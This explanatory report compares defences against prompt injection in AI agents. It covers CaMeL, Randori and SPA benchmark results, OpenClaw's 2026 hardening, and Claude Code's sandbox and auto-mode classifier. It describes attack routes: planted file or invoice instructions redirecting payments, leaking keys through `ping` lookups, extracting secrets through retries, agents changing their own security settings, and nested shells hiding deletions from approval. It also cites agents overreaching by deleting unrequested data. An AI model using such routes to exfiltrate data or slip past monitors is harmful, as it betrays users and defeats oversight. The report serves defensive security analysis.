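Researchers usually measure how much security checks reduce an agent's usefulness with AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in areas such as banking and workplace chat, in which attackers plant instructions in the data. Several teams have compared how many tasks a design completes with and without its checks on data. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on the banking tasks and also reported results for TypeGuard, a related system from another team. In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) tested their own system, a successor to CaMeL that stores information safely between requests.

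| Design and test (no attack under way) | Completed without data checks | Completed with data checks |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL with GPT-5.2, 16 banking tasks | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| CaMeL with MiMo-v2.5, same tasks | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| TypeGuard, 21 workplace chat tasks | 71.4% | 38.1% |
| SPA, single requests | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| SPA, series of related requests | 62.5% | 35.3% |

The checks cut the number of completed tasks by nearly half in every row of the table. The table doesn't include any tasks the designs had already lost by planning in advance, so the total loss compared with an ordinary agent could be larger.

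Girrens and Wang attribute SPA's loss mainly to checks that reject any plan in which untrusted data feeds into a sensitive action. Suppose a user asks her agent to pay an emailed invoice. The account number comes from the invoice, which anyone could have sent, so a strict check blocks the payment even when the invoice is genuine. Many other legitimate tasks also depend on outside information.

A vendor could use the planning step without the data checks. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack in the banking test, the attack needed an action that the plan would never contain. Planning in advance blocks nearly all of those attacks without the data checks, at the completion rates in the middle column. In one exception, the user told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, and CaMeL's planner wrote a program that could carry out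 whatever the file said, restoring the weakness the design was meant to remove.

Garby and colleagues also built their own agent, Randori, which completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2 while its checks were on. Randori first runs its program on invented data. Its planner may also grant exemptions, but only before any untrusted text arrives. For example, if the user asks it to pay the bill in a certain file, the planner may let the program use the account number from that file. With another model, Qwen3.7-plus, forbidding exemptions lowered the completion rate from 75% to 62.5%.

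Randori's 75% is twice CaMeL's 37.5%, but the comparison is weaker than it looks. Garby and colleagues ran the competing system themselves, and Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies. The test also has only 16 tasks, each repeated three times, so the margins of error are around 20 percentage points or more. The result is still encouraging because it suggests that part of the loss in usefulness comes from the particular design rather than from the separation itself.

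### A low attack rate is not a guarantee

Randori resisted the attack in all but 2 of 1,296 attacked runs, and SPA with its data checks resisted every attack on single requests. Other defences also have low reported attack success rates. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Task Shield, which checks whether each action serves the user's goal, let 2.07% of attacks succeed while completing 69.79% of tasks. That looks like a much better trade-off than a design that completes 29% of tasks.

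But these rates describe the attacks in a test, and a real attacker can study the defence and keep changing the wording. Even without such changes, repeated attempts make success more likely. If each email had an independent 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 300 would succeed is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Willison is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because "in web application security 95% is very much a failing grade."

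A perfect score also doesn't rule out some attacks succeeding. With two of its three models, Randori resisted the more difficult attacks in all 141 runs, which covered 47 combinations of task and attack, three times each. Garby and colleagues calculate that this result is compatible with a true resistance rate as low as 92.4%, even for attacks of the same kind.

A guarantee covers every text that an attacker could write. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* defines security by comparison with an agent that has the same plan and checks but whose model never obeys untrusted content. Garby and colleagues have a computer-checked proof that untrusted data can't get past the checks on tools in their own system, even if an attacker has taken over the model completely. The proof applies to programs that contain no exemptions, and it assumes that the developers labelled every source of data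 correctly and put checks on every sensitive tool.

Both successful attacks on Randori relied on an exemption. The user had told the agent to pay as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without exemptions, Randori blocks this attack but also refuses to pay the genuine bill. A guarantee also doesn't cover everything that matters to the user. CaMeL's separation of planning from reading can prevent planted text from adding a new recipient, but the brother could still hear about the wrong iPad.

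An agent's code may also fail to implement its design correctly. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL tracked data inside its interpreter but not in the loop that retries a failed program, so an attacker who could trigger enough retries could extract a secret one bit at a time. A later version can fix this coding error. The error was easier to identify because CaMeL's design specifies exactly which data must not reach whom, whereas a model that usually ignores suspicious emails comes with no such guarantee.

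### Treating the agent like an operating system

Pirch and colleagues compare the runtime to an operating system's kernel and also ask which of an operating system's protections agents could adopt. Some, such as sandboxes and network traffic filters, carry over almost unchanged, while others need adapting. For example, operating systems keep each program's memory separate, but all four agents in the study put every tool's results into the same text for the model. A runtime could instead give each tool only the information it needs.

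NVIDIA's NemoClaw is a wrapper that encloses OpenClaw without changing it. Of the 16 attacks that worked on plain OpenClaw, 11 still worked on NemoClaw. The wrapper stopped four of the five attacks on the agent's code, settings and credentials, and it stopped the agent from opening arbitrary web pages. It stopped none of the five attacks that crossed from one user or skill to another, because both sides of those boundaries were inside the wrapper. A company can add a wrapper to somebody else's agent fairly quickly, but the agent's own developers have to build the boundaries inside it.

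*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends a monitor outside the model that checks every action before it happens. The paper examines 11 attacks on real products, and in all of them information ended up somewhere it should not have gone. In one, an attacker planted an instruction for Claude Code to read secret keys and send them out. Claude Code required approval for many commands that could contact unknown addresses, but not for `ping`, which tests whether another computer responds. The attacker could receive the keys as part of the address that `ping` looked up. Requiring approval for `ping` would fix only that gap, whereas a monitor that covers all outgoing traffic wouldn't depend on someone having thought of every command.

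The comparison with operating systems fails when someone has to write the rules. An Android app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. An agent's task depends on what the user types and may change along the way. Something has to translate "find out which iPad it was and tell my brother" into exact permissions, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats reliable translation as an open research problem. The comparison also fails because processors can mark parts of memory as data never to be run as code, and Pirch and colleagues acknowledge that language models have no reliable equivalent.

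### Is the trade-off inherent?

Steinberger comes close to saying that prompt injection is a weakness of the design when he calls it an unsolved problem for the whole industry, and Durnas says so outright. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues similarly think that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as they depend on the current class of language models.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues conclude that developers should build agents with narrower powers, and they expect an email assistant that plans in advance to remain useful for most requests. Li and colleagues also blame the combination of powers in these agents but treat it as a problem for software engineers to solve. Pirch and colleagues are more optimistic because most of the protections already existed in at least one of the four agents they examined, though no agent had all of them. They think combining these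 protections would make agents safer without new research.

The pessimists are right about some tasks. If the user wants the agent to do whatever a document says, whoever controls the document controls the agent, and no arrangement of models and monitors can change that. Garby and colleagues report that CaMeL and Randori both failed when asked to pay a bill as a file instructs, and they regard this as a limit of the whole approach. In the iPad request, however, the user supplies the recipient, and the agent needs only a product name from the mailbox. Careful design can protect that task with little loss of convenience, so the trade-off depends on the request as well as on how much access the agent has.

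A better design may be harder to bring to OpenClaw's existing users than to new users of another product. Pirch and colleagues note that developers build wrappers partly because adding security to an existing agent is difficult and error-prone. OpenClaw's skills were written for a loop in which the model reads each result before it chooses the next step. A version that set the whole plan in advance would probably break many of those skills, so it would be easier to offer as a separate mode than to impose in an update.

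## What did OpenClaw's later versions fix, and what did the fixes cost?

OpenClaw's developers kept the loop in which the model reads each result before choosing the next step, and fixed the software around it. During 2026 they made it much harder for a stranger to reach someone's agent or use its owner's permissions. They changed much less about what the agent is allowed to do on an ordinary installation. In April they made it the explicit default for the agent to run shell commands without a permission prompt, and their documentation still listed that default in late November.

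### Logins became mandatory in stages

On 26 January, OpenClaw's startup check began to require an actual token or password for gateways that other machines could reach. Version 2026.1.29 then fixed the flaw that let attackers steal tokens through a link. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* dates the first public disclosure to 3 February, so owners who updated at once had the fix before most attackers could have read about the flaw.

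The gateway still trusted some connections from its own machine, which was dangerous behind a reverse proxy, where outside visitors look local. NewReleases' *npm openclaw 2026.3.31*, a copy of the project's release notes, records a partial fix at the end of March. Gateways set up for a trusted proxy now required the configured token for direct local connections.

Version 2.0 moved the authentication check to setup. If a network installation would expose OpenClaw without authentication, the installer stops before it changes anything, according to Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*. OpenClaw still does not always require a login. Its security notes for version 2.0, *v2026.8.1*, include repairs to a mode that lets local programs connect without one.

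A mandatory login also does little if the token is public. E2B's *Quick start*, a guide to running OpenClaw on E2B's cloud machines, has users open the gateway to the network and turn on the `dangerouslyDisableDeviceAuth` setting. Token login stays on, but if the user supplies no token, the sample code uses `my-gateway-token`, which anyone can read in the guide. The agent at least runs on E2B's machine rather than the user's laptop, so an intruder would get only the accounts and files the user had given the agent.

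### February's repairs

The February releases mostly closed individual security holes. One fix listed in NewReleases' *github openclaw/openclaw v2026.2.1* checks that any file the agent tries to send is inside the sandbox's folder. Two weeks later, NewReleases' *github openclaw/openclaw v2026.2.14* listed more than 40 entries marked as security fixes, a few of which changed defaults. An optional memory add-on stopped saving what users said unless they asked it to. Apps looking for a gateway on the local network stopped trusting the connection details in the gateway's announcements, and these apps now connect automatically only to a gateway they have trusted before.

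One entry records a deliberate compromise for Google Chat. The developers deprecated one way of listing approved senders by email address and required a permanent account number there instead, but they kept plain email addresses working "for usability".

Some of the flaws were in the security controls themselves. Before version 2026.2.2, a program with permission to send messages but not to approve commands could still approve them by sending `/approve` in the chat. NVD's *CVE-2026-28473* explains that the gateway ran the chat command with its own, higher privileges and skipped the permission check.

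A stricter default may also have lasted only one release. OpenClaw's "heartbeat" can wake an agent at intervals so that it can act without a new request. A user's post, *OpenClaw v2026.2.25*, reports that version 2026.2.24 blocked heartbeat runs from sending direct messages by default and that the next version allowed them again. NewReleases' *npm openclaw 2026.2.25* confirms that a setting with the options "allow" and "block" replaced the old switch. The same release clarified in the setup notice that OpenClaw assumes a single trusted operator and that anyone sharing an agent has to lock it down.

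### Stricter in March, looser in April

The release of 31 March was one of the strictest. If a scan found dangerous code in a plugin, or the scan failed, OpenClaw blocked the installation unless the user added `--dangerously-force-unsafe-install`. The agent could no longer run commands on a paired device, such as a second computer, until the owner separately approved the device for that purpose.

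Within days, version 2026.4.2 repaired some of the damage. Local programs had been failing with "pairing required" errors since the March release, and the same problem had kept agents from starting helper agents. NewReleases' *npm openclaw 2026.4.2* also records a new default for shell commands, "YOLO mode", which has no list of allowed commands and no prompts.

The wording implies that the default was previously stricter, at least nominally. But the release notes of 14 February describe the mode that restricts commands to an approved list as "not enabled by default". Many owners may therefore have seen few prompts even before the April version made that the official default.

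This is better evidence than the launch that convenience shaped the defaults. In January OpenClaw was a hobby project with little time for security. By April its maintainers had handled hundreds of vulnerability reports, and they still chose to have no prompts. The release notes give no reason, but in a May blog post OpenClaw wrote that prompts arrive faster than anyone can read them, and that after a few minutes users "flip on YOLO mode so work can continue". Anthropic's experiment with professional testers suggests that the maintainers were right that such prompts protect little. But they removed a weak control without turning on the sandbox, so on an ordinary installation the main limit on a command was the permissions of the owner's account.

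Later that month the developers restricted which settings the agent could change. A list of protected settings was supposed to keep the owner's agent from changing sensitive ones, but the developers maintained it by hand and had not kept it up to date as they added settings. A planted instruction could therefore get the agent to loosen the rules for running commands or redirect its network traffic, and the change would survive a restart. According to OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr*, version 2026.4.23 lets the agent change only the settings on an approved list. This probably made OpenClaw less convenient for people who configure their agent by talking to it. Version 2.0 added the choice of default model to the approved list.

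### The controls described in May

The May post describes several controls as finished, partly finished or experimental, and is unusually frank about what they don't stop.

#### Files

OpenClaw's developers collected their file-path checks into a shared library called fs-safe, which refuses paths that lead outside the permitted folder. Without these checks, a file name beginning with `../`, which means "one folder up", could make a plugin that may write only in its own folder overwrite a file elsewhere. The library protects against mistakes in code that handles files, but a plugin that may run shell commands can still write anywhere the owner can.

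fs-safe also leaves a short gap. The notes for version 2.0 explain that the software checks for links leading out of the folder before it opens a file, not as part of the same step. An attacker who swaps the file for a link between the check and the opening can still get out. OpenClaw's sandboxes had the same kind of flaw. GCVE's *CVE-2026-41296* (2026) describes one that let attackers read any file until version 2026.3.31, and ClawSpiral's *Four Critical OpenClaw Vulnerabilities Patched, 245,000 Servers Were Exposed* (2026) reports another in an optional sandbox called OpenShell. The headline exaggerates. At least one of the four flaws has a severity rating of high, not critical, and a publicly reachable server is exposed to a flaw in OpenShell only if its owner uses OpenShell.

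#### Network requests

An agent fetches web addresses that other people supply, and some may point back into the owner's network. OpenClaw first checked each address before fetching it. That fails because the software looks up the address twice, once for the check and once for the fetch, and an attacker can change where it points between the two lookups.

Proxyline delays the decision to allow or block a request until the moment of connection. It sends OpenClaw's traffic through a proxy, a program that passes on network requests and can refuse forbidden destinations. Proxyline only routes the traffic, so somebody still has to supply the proxy and write its rules. Programs that the agent starts may also bypass it. Proxyline is therefore quite useful to companies that already run such a proxy, but of no use to most households.

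#### Skills and plugins

ClawHub, the marketplace, checks packages using its own scanner, the malware service VirusTotal, checks of the code and its origin, and human moderators. It attaches the result to a specific version of a package, and OpenClaw won't install a version that ClawHub has marked as malicious and quarantined. Users can still install plugins from elsewhere.

The scanner also wrongly flagged many skills. In its spring account of the repairs, OpenClaw reported closing more than 700 moderation issues in one month, about 460 of them appeals from authors over these errors. The errors made extra work for authors that users never see. These figures don't show how many malicious skills the scanner missed.

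Version 2.0 added a screen that lists the permissions an outside plugin requests and asks the user again if an update requests more. The screen can't show whether the plugin's code is trustworthy. Plugins that were already enabled keep their access without a review.

#### Approvals

OpenClaw's approval rules used to check only the outermost command, so an agent could hide a deletion inside a second shell. OpenClaw now checks the commands inside common wrappers. It can also highlight them in the approval prompt, but highlighting is off by default, according to its current documentation, *Exec approvals*.

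The developers considered this the easier half of the problem. Deciding when to ask is harder, because a fixed list doesn't account for whether a command fits the task. They were experimenting with contextual approval, an attempt to judge whether the user wanted a particular action. The documentation now describes an "auto" mode, which an owner has to select. In this mode, a reviewer allows a command once, refuses it with a reason, or asks a human.

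### What version 2.0 changed by default

OpenClaw released version 2.0, numbered 2026.8.1, on 31 August. Setup became shorter mainly because the installer looks for model access the user already has, such as a ChatGPT or Claude sign-in, an API key or a model on the computer. It tests the choice before saving it. These changes don't require looser defaults, and the installer now blocks network installations without a login.

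A September release went further for machines without a screen, such as rented servers. Its "Quick Start" path, described in OpenClaw's *v2026.9.1*, gives the owner a one-time link to the control panel and a template for an SSH tunnel. The maintainers had recommended such tunnels in January, but many owners put the panel directly on the internet instead. In this case the convenient path is also the safer one, which is good evidence that an easy installation doesn't have to be insecure.

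#### Sandbox and prompts

TechSpot correctly reports that the sandbox stayed off by default, and the release notes confirm that "Direct execution remains the default". OpenClaw already had a sandbox in January, although ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a machine summary of an article in The Register, describes it as new. Version 2.0 added separate sandboxes for guests who share an installation, if the administrator requires them. In June, OpenClaw described the sandbox as imperfect but said it "materially limits filesystem and process access when the model does something dumb". Most owners would benefit from that limit, but they have to change the setting to get it.

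Reports that approvals stayed off are also correct for ordinary commands. On 25 November, the documentation still listed "full" access and "off" for prompts as the defaults for commands on the owner's computer.

Owners who turn prompts on get better ones than before. If an owner clicks "Always allow here", the rule covers only that exact command in that folder. When a command runs a script, OpenClaw checks that the script hasn't changed since the approval. This avoids the problem with rules that allow any Python program. But an approved script may load other files, which OpenClaw doesn't fully track. Another setting, also off by default, makes the agent ask before it runs code typed directly into a Python command, even if a rule allows Python.

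#### Stored secrets

Version 2.0 introduced a Secret Store with two kinds of entries. Commands can read an "agent-readable" value, so they could print it or send it anywhere. A protected value stays hidden from the model. The agent writes a command with a placeholder, and OpenClaw inserts the real value only when the request goes to an approved address. This resembles the proxy that Singapore's IMDA had recommended in May.

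According to the release notes, OpenClaw doesn't encrypt the stored values. It relies on the computer's file permissions to protect them, so a program running under the owner's account can probably read them, as can anyone who obtains an unprotected copy of the folder. OpenClaw can insert the values only into encrypted web requests from commands that run on the gateway's own machine and respect its proxy settings. Owners can keep their secrets in 1Password or HashiCorp Vault instead, but they then have to set up another product.

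#### Planted instructions

OpenClaw now labels text from web searches, plugins and other network tools as untrusted before the model reads it. According to the release notes, hostile text can still influence the model.

OpenClaw's security overview from October says that the product "ships with conservative defaults" and that people who keep them are "in good shape". The defaults it lists (loopback, approved groups and pairing codes for strangers) all limit who can reach the agent. The same page notes that an agent with the messaging tool can by default send messages across conversations and chat services. An agent that obeyed the advertisement in the iPad example would therefore already have a way to send out the private messages.

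#### A default that became looser

OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2* warns people who run several agents on one gateway to check their settings before upgrading. Unless they have set a limit, agents with the relevant tools can now read and search other agents' conversations, including those of other users. The change makes sense for a team that wants its agents to share knowledge, but an owner who updated for the security fixes without reading the notes gave her agents new access.

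Releases have continued since, and Releasebot's *OpenClaw Release Notes* lists version 2026.11.3 on 10 November.

### What 1,309 reports can show

The project received 1,309 reports from 10 January to 30 April, about twelve a day. It closed 746 as invalid and published 535. Of the 109 marked critical, it published 14 and closed 95.

Steinberger concludes that the closer a report is to "critical", the more likely it is to be nonsense. The project judged 87% of critical reports invalid, compared with 57% of all reports, but it used its own definition of a flaw. The "invalid" reports therefore include worthless ones as well as ones about dangers, such as most prompt injection, that the maintainers consider part of the product.

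The 535 published advisories are solid evidence that OpenClaw had many real flaws and that its maintainers worked through them in public. They don't measure how many people were attacked or how many flaws remain. The number also depends on how hard people look for flaws. In mid-February, Fort reported in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures* that his company's AI system had found 15 vulnerabilities in a couple of weeks. Steinberger says reports later dropped significantly because of the hardening. That is plausible, though some researchers may have moved on to other projects.

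By May the project had also written 148 rules that automatically search new code for past mistakes, each based on an earlier advisory, report or review finding. These rules can stop an old bug from returning, and they sometimes catch a similar one.

### The Trail of Bits audit

The security company Trail of Bits reviewed OpenClaw under Patch the Planet, a programme it runs with OpenAI. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the project's own account, lists 24 confirmed vulnerabilities: 2 of high severity, 16 medium, 6 low and none critical. Versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33 (a long-term support version) include fixes for everything the developers could act on.

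"Confirmed" matters because AI models did part of the searching. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) warns that such models also produce plausible false alarms, which maintainers then have to sort out. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* says that engineers in this programme check the findings first.

The summary describes several recurring causes:

- Permissions got lost along the way when one agent passed work to another. A guest's restricted request could, for example, turn into a less restricted one.
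- The software had more than one internal name for the same thing, so a rule attached to one name might not apply under another.
- The program checked one resource or action and then used a different one.
- Long-running tasks could keep access that the owner had already withdrawn.

These causes closely resemble those Suwansathit and colleagues found in the spring advisories, so hundreds of patches had evidently not removed the common cause. Version 2.0 does more to address it. An approval now stays tied to the person, session and exact command that received it, removing a device ends its access, and scheduled work keeps the restrictions it started with.

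OpenAI employs OpenClaw's creator and is a major donor to the foundation, so the audit's sponsor was not disinterested. The maintainers also help plan each review in the programme. But the 24 confirmed vulnerabilities suggest that the auditors looked hard. The larger limitation is that the count includes only what the maintainers define as flaws, and their definition excludes running commands without prompting the user.

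### Lost features and broken upgrades

Steinberger writes that some of the hardening "cost regular users features". The team tightened lists of approved users and commands, and accepted that this would break some things on single computers where the old behaviour had been fine. He adds that most of the hardening addresses threats from multiple users, which most owners never face.

This makes the trade between security and convenience less simple. People with one agent on one laptop lost features to changes that protect companies that share agents. The sandbox would protect those same people from planted instructions, but it stayed off because it might have inconvenienced them more.

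The release notes give specific examples of the cost:

- In February, NewReleases' *github openclaw/openclaw v2026.2.12* announced that outside services could no longer choose which conversation their messages went to. Owners could restore the old behaviour with a setting.
- Some owners' agents silently ignored direct messages after an upgrade, because a list of approved senders had ended up empty. NewReleases' *npm openclaw 2026.2.26* records the repair.
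- "Always allow" rules saved from prompts before version 2.0 stopped working. Owners had to approve the same commands again, although rules they had written by hand survived.
- Version 2.0 moved conversations into a database. Owners who go back to an older version have to restore their old conversations first and can't see the newer ones there.

OpenClaw's developers paused their usual releases for nearly seven weeks before version 2.0, partly to avoid breaking existing agents. Version 2026.8.2 then made upgrades more reliable.

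Evidence of complaints is patchy. Many repair notes credit the users who reported a failure, and the notes for 2026.9.2 list one user's problem with upgrading a Discord connection as still unsolved. But the notes include no total for complaints and don't separate people annoyed by a security measure from people who hit an ordinary bug.

The public figures don't show that the hardening drove users away. GitHub stars kept rising through the spring, and in *OpenClaw Threat*, a hostile post from around March, flyingpenguin lamented that OpenClaw was more than a fad. The September releases still had more than 200 contributors each. But people rarely remove a star when they stop using a program. TechSpot thinks most people have moved on to agents inside apps they already pay for, but gives no figures.

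### Did old installations receive the fixes?

In February the developers added a built-in updater, but changelogs-info's *openclaw 2026.2.22* (2026) lists it as off by default. Version 2.0 checks for updates by default, but this helps only if the owner installs them. Cautious owners could get the audit's fixes without taking all of version 2.0 by installing the support version 2026.7.33.

The best public data on which versions people run is SecurityScorecard's February scan. It found mostly outdated control panels, but it was done within two weeks of the January fix. No comparable figure seems to exist for the summer or autumn. Version 2.0 lets owners send anonymous usage statistics with the update check, so the project may eventually learn more, but only from those who opt in.

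Updating also doesn't always bring the new protection. Conversations that began before version 2.0 and plugins that were already enabled keep their earlier permissions. From version 2026.9.1, the updater stops if it can't safely carry over the owner's approval rules or plugin permissions. This prevents a broken installation but leaves the owner on the older version until she fixes the problem.

### The launch weaknesses today

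The middle column gives the latest state in OpenClaw's release notes and documentation up to late November 2026.

| Weakness at launch | Latest documented state | Function lost or work added |
|---|---|---|
| Owners could put a gateway online without a working login | Setup stops network installations that lack one; container images still listen on an exposed address | Owners must set a token or password |
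| Gateway trusted programs on the same machine | Token required for direct local connections on trusted-proxy gateways; a local mode without login remains | Some local programs failed after the March release |
| A malicious link could steal the token | Fixed in 2026.1.29 | None reported |
| Agent ran shell commands with few or no prompts | No prompts, as the explicit default since April | None, unless the owner turns prompts on |
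| Sandbox off | Still off | None, unless the owner turns it on |
| Logins stored in readable files | Secret Store can hide them from the model but does not encrypt them | Hidden logins work only for some web requests |
| Lists of approved senders relied on names that can change | Telegram requires account numbers; Google Chat still accepts email addresses | Telegram owners had to convert their lists |
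| Apps trusted announcements on the local network | Apps connect automatically only to a gateway they already trust | First connection takes an extra step |
| Marketplace skills without review | ClawHub scans them, and OpenClaw refuses versions marked malicious and quarantined | False alarms for authors; extra consent screens for plugins |
| Agent could change security settings | Agent may change only settings on an approved list | Owners must change the others themselves |
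| Model could obey planted instructions | OpenClaw labels outside text as untrusted, but the model may still obey it | None reported |

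## Can sandboxes and automatic checks replace permission prompts?

OpenClaw's maintainers turned permission prompts off by default and put nothing in their place, but other vendors have tried to replace them with sandboxes or automatic review. A sandbox limits what a command can do, whether or not anyone has read it. In automatic review, another model approves or blocks the command.

Claude Code has both, along with manual approval and a bypass mode:

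| Control | Protection | Interruptions | Setup work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | Depends on the user noticing a dangerous request | Before most edits, commands and network requests | None |
| Sandbox | Blocks commands from changing files or contacting sites outside a boundary; doesn't judge what they do inside it | When a command needs something outside the boundary | Little on a Mac, more on Linux and Windows, and more again for tools that need wider access |
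| Automatic review | Blocks most dangerous actions but misses some | Few, mostly after repeated blocks | Little at first; companies have to list the systems they trust |
| Bypass mode | Almost none | Almost none | None, or a container or virtual machine to contain the damage |

Anthropic tells users to run bypass mode only inside a container or virtual machine, where a mistake can't affect the rest of the computer. Users can also combine the sandbox with automatic review by a model, which makes sense because the two fail in different ways. A sandbox that allows wanted deletions inside the project folder also allows unwanted ones, and the model may approve a command that the sandbox would block.

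### Claude Code's sandbox

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, the article that introduced the sandbox, reports that it reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use.

In a sandbox, the operating system limits what each shell command can do. In May 2026, according to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, a command could by default change files only in the current project folder, but it could read nearly everything on the computer. It could contact only approved web addresses, and a new address triggered a prompt. Any program that the command starts has the same limits. A Python script inside the sandbox therefore can't delete family photos outside that folder, even if a saved rule lets Python run without asking.

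An effective sandbox has to limit access to both files and the network. Without network limits, an agent that obeyed a planted instruction could read a password file and send it out. If the sandbox limited only the network, the agent could change system files to regain network access.

The limits also break some ordinary tools. Docker doesn't work inside the sandbox, and neither does Watchman, which tracks changes to files. Other tools need permission to write outside the project folder. Mac users have nothing extra to install, but Linux users need two packages and, on recent versions of Ubuntu, a new security profile. On Windows, the sandbox works only inside WSL2, a Linux system that runs within Windows.

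Users can exempt a tool that doesn't work in the sandbox, and it then runs with their full access. Claude Code may also retry a failed command outside the sandbox. In manual mode this normally triggers a prompt, but a saved rule that allows the command also approves the retry. A rule that broadly allows Python commands can therefore undo much of the sandbox's protection unless the user turns retries off. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it by default.

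Anthropic's October documentation still lists the sandbox as off by default. In March the company had called sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring. That is fair for a programmer on Linux who uses Docker every day, but less convincing for someone on a Mac whose agent works on documents in one folder. She could turn the sandbox on with one command and would probably notice little difference.

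The introductory article also overstated the sandbox's protection when it said that even a successful prompt injection is "fully isolated". The sandbox covers shell commands, but the agent's built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages follow the permission rules instead. Anthropic's later guide to isolation warns that any setup with network access can still leak data the agent can read.

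### NemoClaw and OpenShell

NVIDIA's NemoClaw sandboxes all of OpenClaw, not just its shell commands, and uses a runtime called OpenShell to enforce the limits. According to the October version of NVIDIA's *Network Policies*, the agent can write to its own workspace and a temporary folder, and it can read system files but not change them. OpenShell also keeps the model provider's key outside the sandbox and adds it to outgoing requests, so the agent never has the key and can't leak it.

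OpenShell blocks connections to any address that its policy doesn't list. The starting list contains only NVIDIA's model service, OpenClaw's website and documentation, the ClawHub marketplace, and a software registry that OpenClaw may use to install plugins. In April, NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* also listed GitHub and Telegram. NVIDIA has since removed both, so this default became stricter after release.

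During setup, the owner chooses one of four tiers, which determines what is added to the list. Restricted adds nothing by itself. Balanced, the default, adds software registries and web search but no messaging apps. Open adds messaging apps and Outlook. An owner who accepted Balanced would have to enable a messaging app, and probably access to her mail, before the agent could answer the question about the iPad.

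If the agent tries to reach an address that isn't on the list, OpenShell blocks the connection and shows the request in a terminal program. The owner can then allow that address for the rest of the session. NemoClaw therefore still uses prompts, but at the edge of the sandbox. They should be much rarer, though someone without a technical background may not understand a request that shows only an address, a port and a program.

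The Personal tier avoids most of these prompts by opening the two standard web ports to nearly every address, including other devices on the owner's network. NVIDIA warns that an agent on this tier can send files or any credentials it can see to any service without asking. It recommends the tier only for "trusted prompts and data", which rules out an ordinary inbox. The Personal tier has the weakest network limits, even though its name best describes a household assistant. The file limits still apply, and owners get this tier only if they choose it.

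Even the strict tiers protect only the boundary. In tests by Pirch and colleagues, most attacks that worked on plain OpenClaw also worked inside NemoClaw.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic built auto mode for people who wanted fewer prompts without the work of a sandbox or the danger of bypass mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and the product's current documentation describe roughly these steps:

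1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt.
2. If no rule applies, the agent may read files and edit those in the project folder without review. Programmers can usually inspect and reverse such edits with version control, software that keeps earlier copies. Changes to sensitive files, such as the agent's own settings, still need a check.
3. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a model that sees the user's messages and the proposed action. It gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking.
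4. If the quick check flags the action, the classifier examines it again, this time reasoning before it decides.
5. If the classifier still blocks the action, the agent receives the refusal and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

A separate check scans web pages, files and command output before the agent reads them. If something looks like a planted instruction, the check adds a warning that directs the agent back to the user's request. The classifier does not see this outside content or the agent's explanations, so neither can mislead it into approving an action.

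A vague request doesn't count as consent to a destructive action. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, asking the agent to "clean up the repo" does not authorise it to overwrite a project's shared history, but asking it specifically to overwrite that history does. However, the classifier should block the agent from sending private data to an outside destination whatever the user says. To send the data anyway, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

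Auto mode also suspends broad rules that many users have saved, such as those allowing every shell command or any Python program. Claude Code normally applies a user's rules before it consults the classifier, so these rules would let the commands that could do the most damage skip review. They stay in the settings file and apply again when the user leaves auto mode. Narrow rules, such as one for a particular test command, stay in force unless the user sets the classifier to review every shell command.

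This is one of the best parts of the design as a retrofit because users don't have to do anything. In manual mode, suspending the same rules would have brought back all the prompts that people had saved those rules to avoid.

### Ten dangerous actions in 10,000

Anthropic published the classifier's first error rates in March 2026. The classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, and Anthropic counts these blocks as false alarms. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overreached, for example by deleting something the user hadn't clearly asked it to delete. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data out.

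Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and ten of them are dangerous. The ten are an assumption, because nobody has measured the true share. Anthropic's rates, including those for the quick check by itself, would give these results:

| | Quick check only | Quick check followed by slower check |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions blocked, out of 9,990 | 849 | 40 |
| Dangerous actions missed, out of 10 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

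With both checks, about eight of the 48 blocked actions would be dangerous and 40 would be false alarms. Those false alarms are tolerable because the agent can usually find another way without involving the user. The slower check removes about 800 false alarms but lets one more dangerous action through. Many users would accept that trade-off, but Anthropic chose it for them when it tuned the classifier.

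The figure of 1.7 is very uncertain because it comes from a small sample. The 17% miss rate is about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. On average, between one and three of the ten dangerous actions would then get through. If the misses were independent, a 17% miss rate would give only about a 15% chance of catching all ten.

The sample may also be unrepresentative. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample leaves out harm that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to.

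For comparison, the paid testers in Anthropic's August experiment would have let eight or nine of the ten through, although they saw different commands. A careful reviewer might do much better than either. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode is a substantial improvement on bypass mode but "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every request carefully.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

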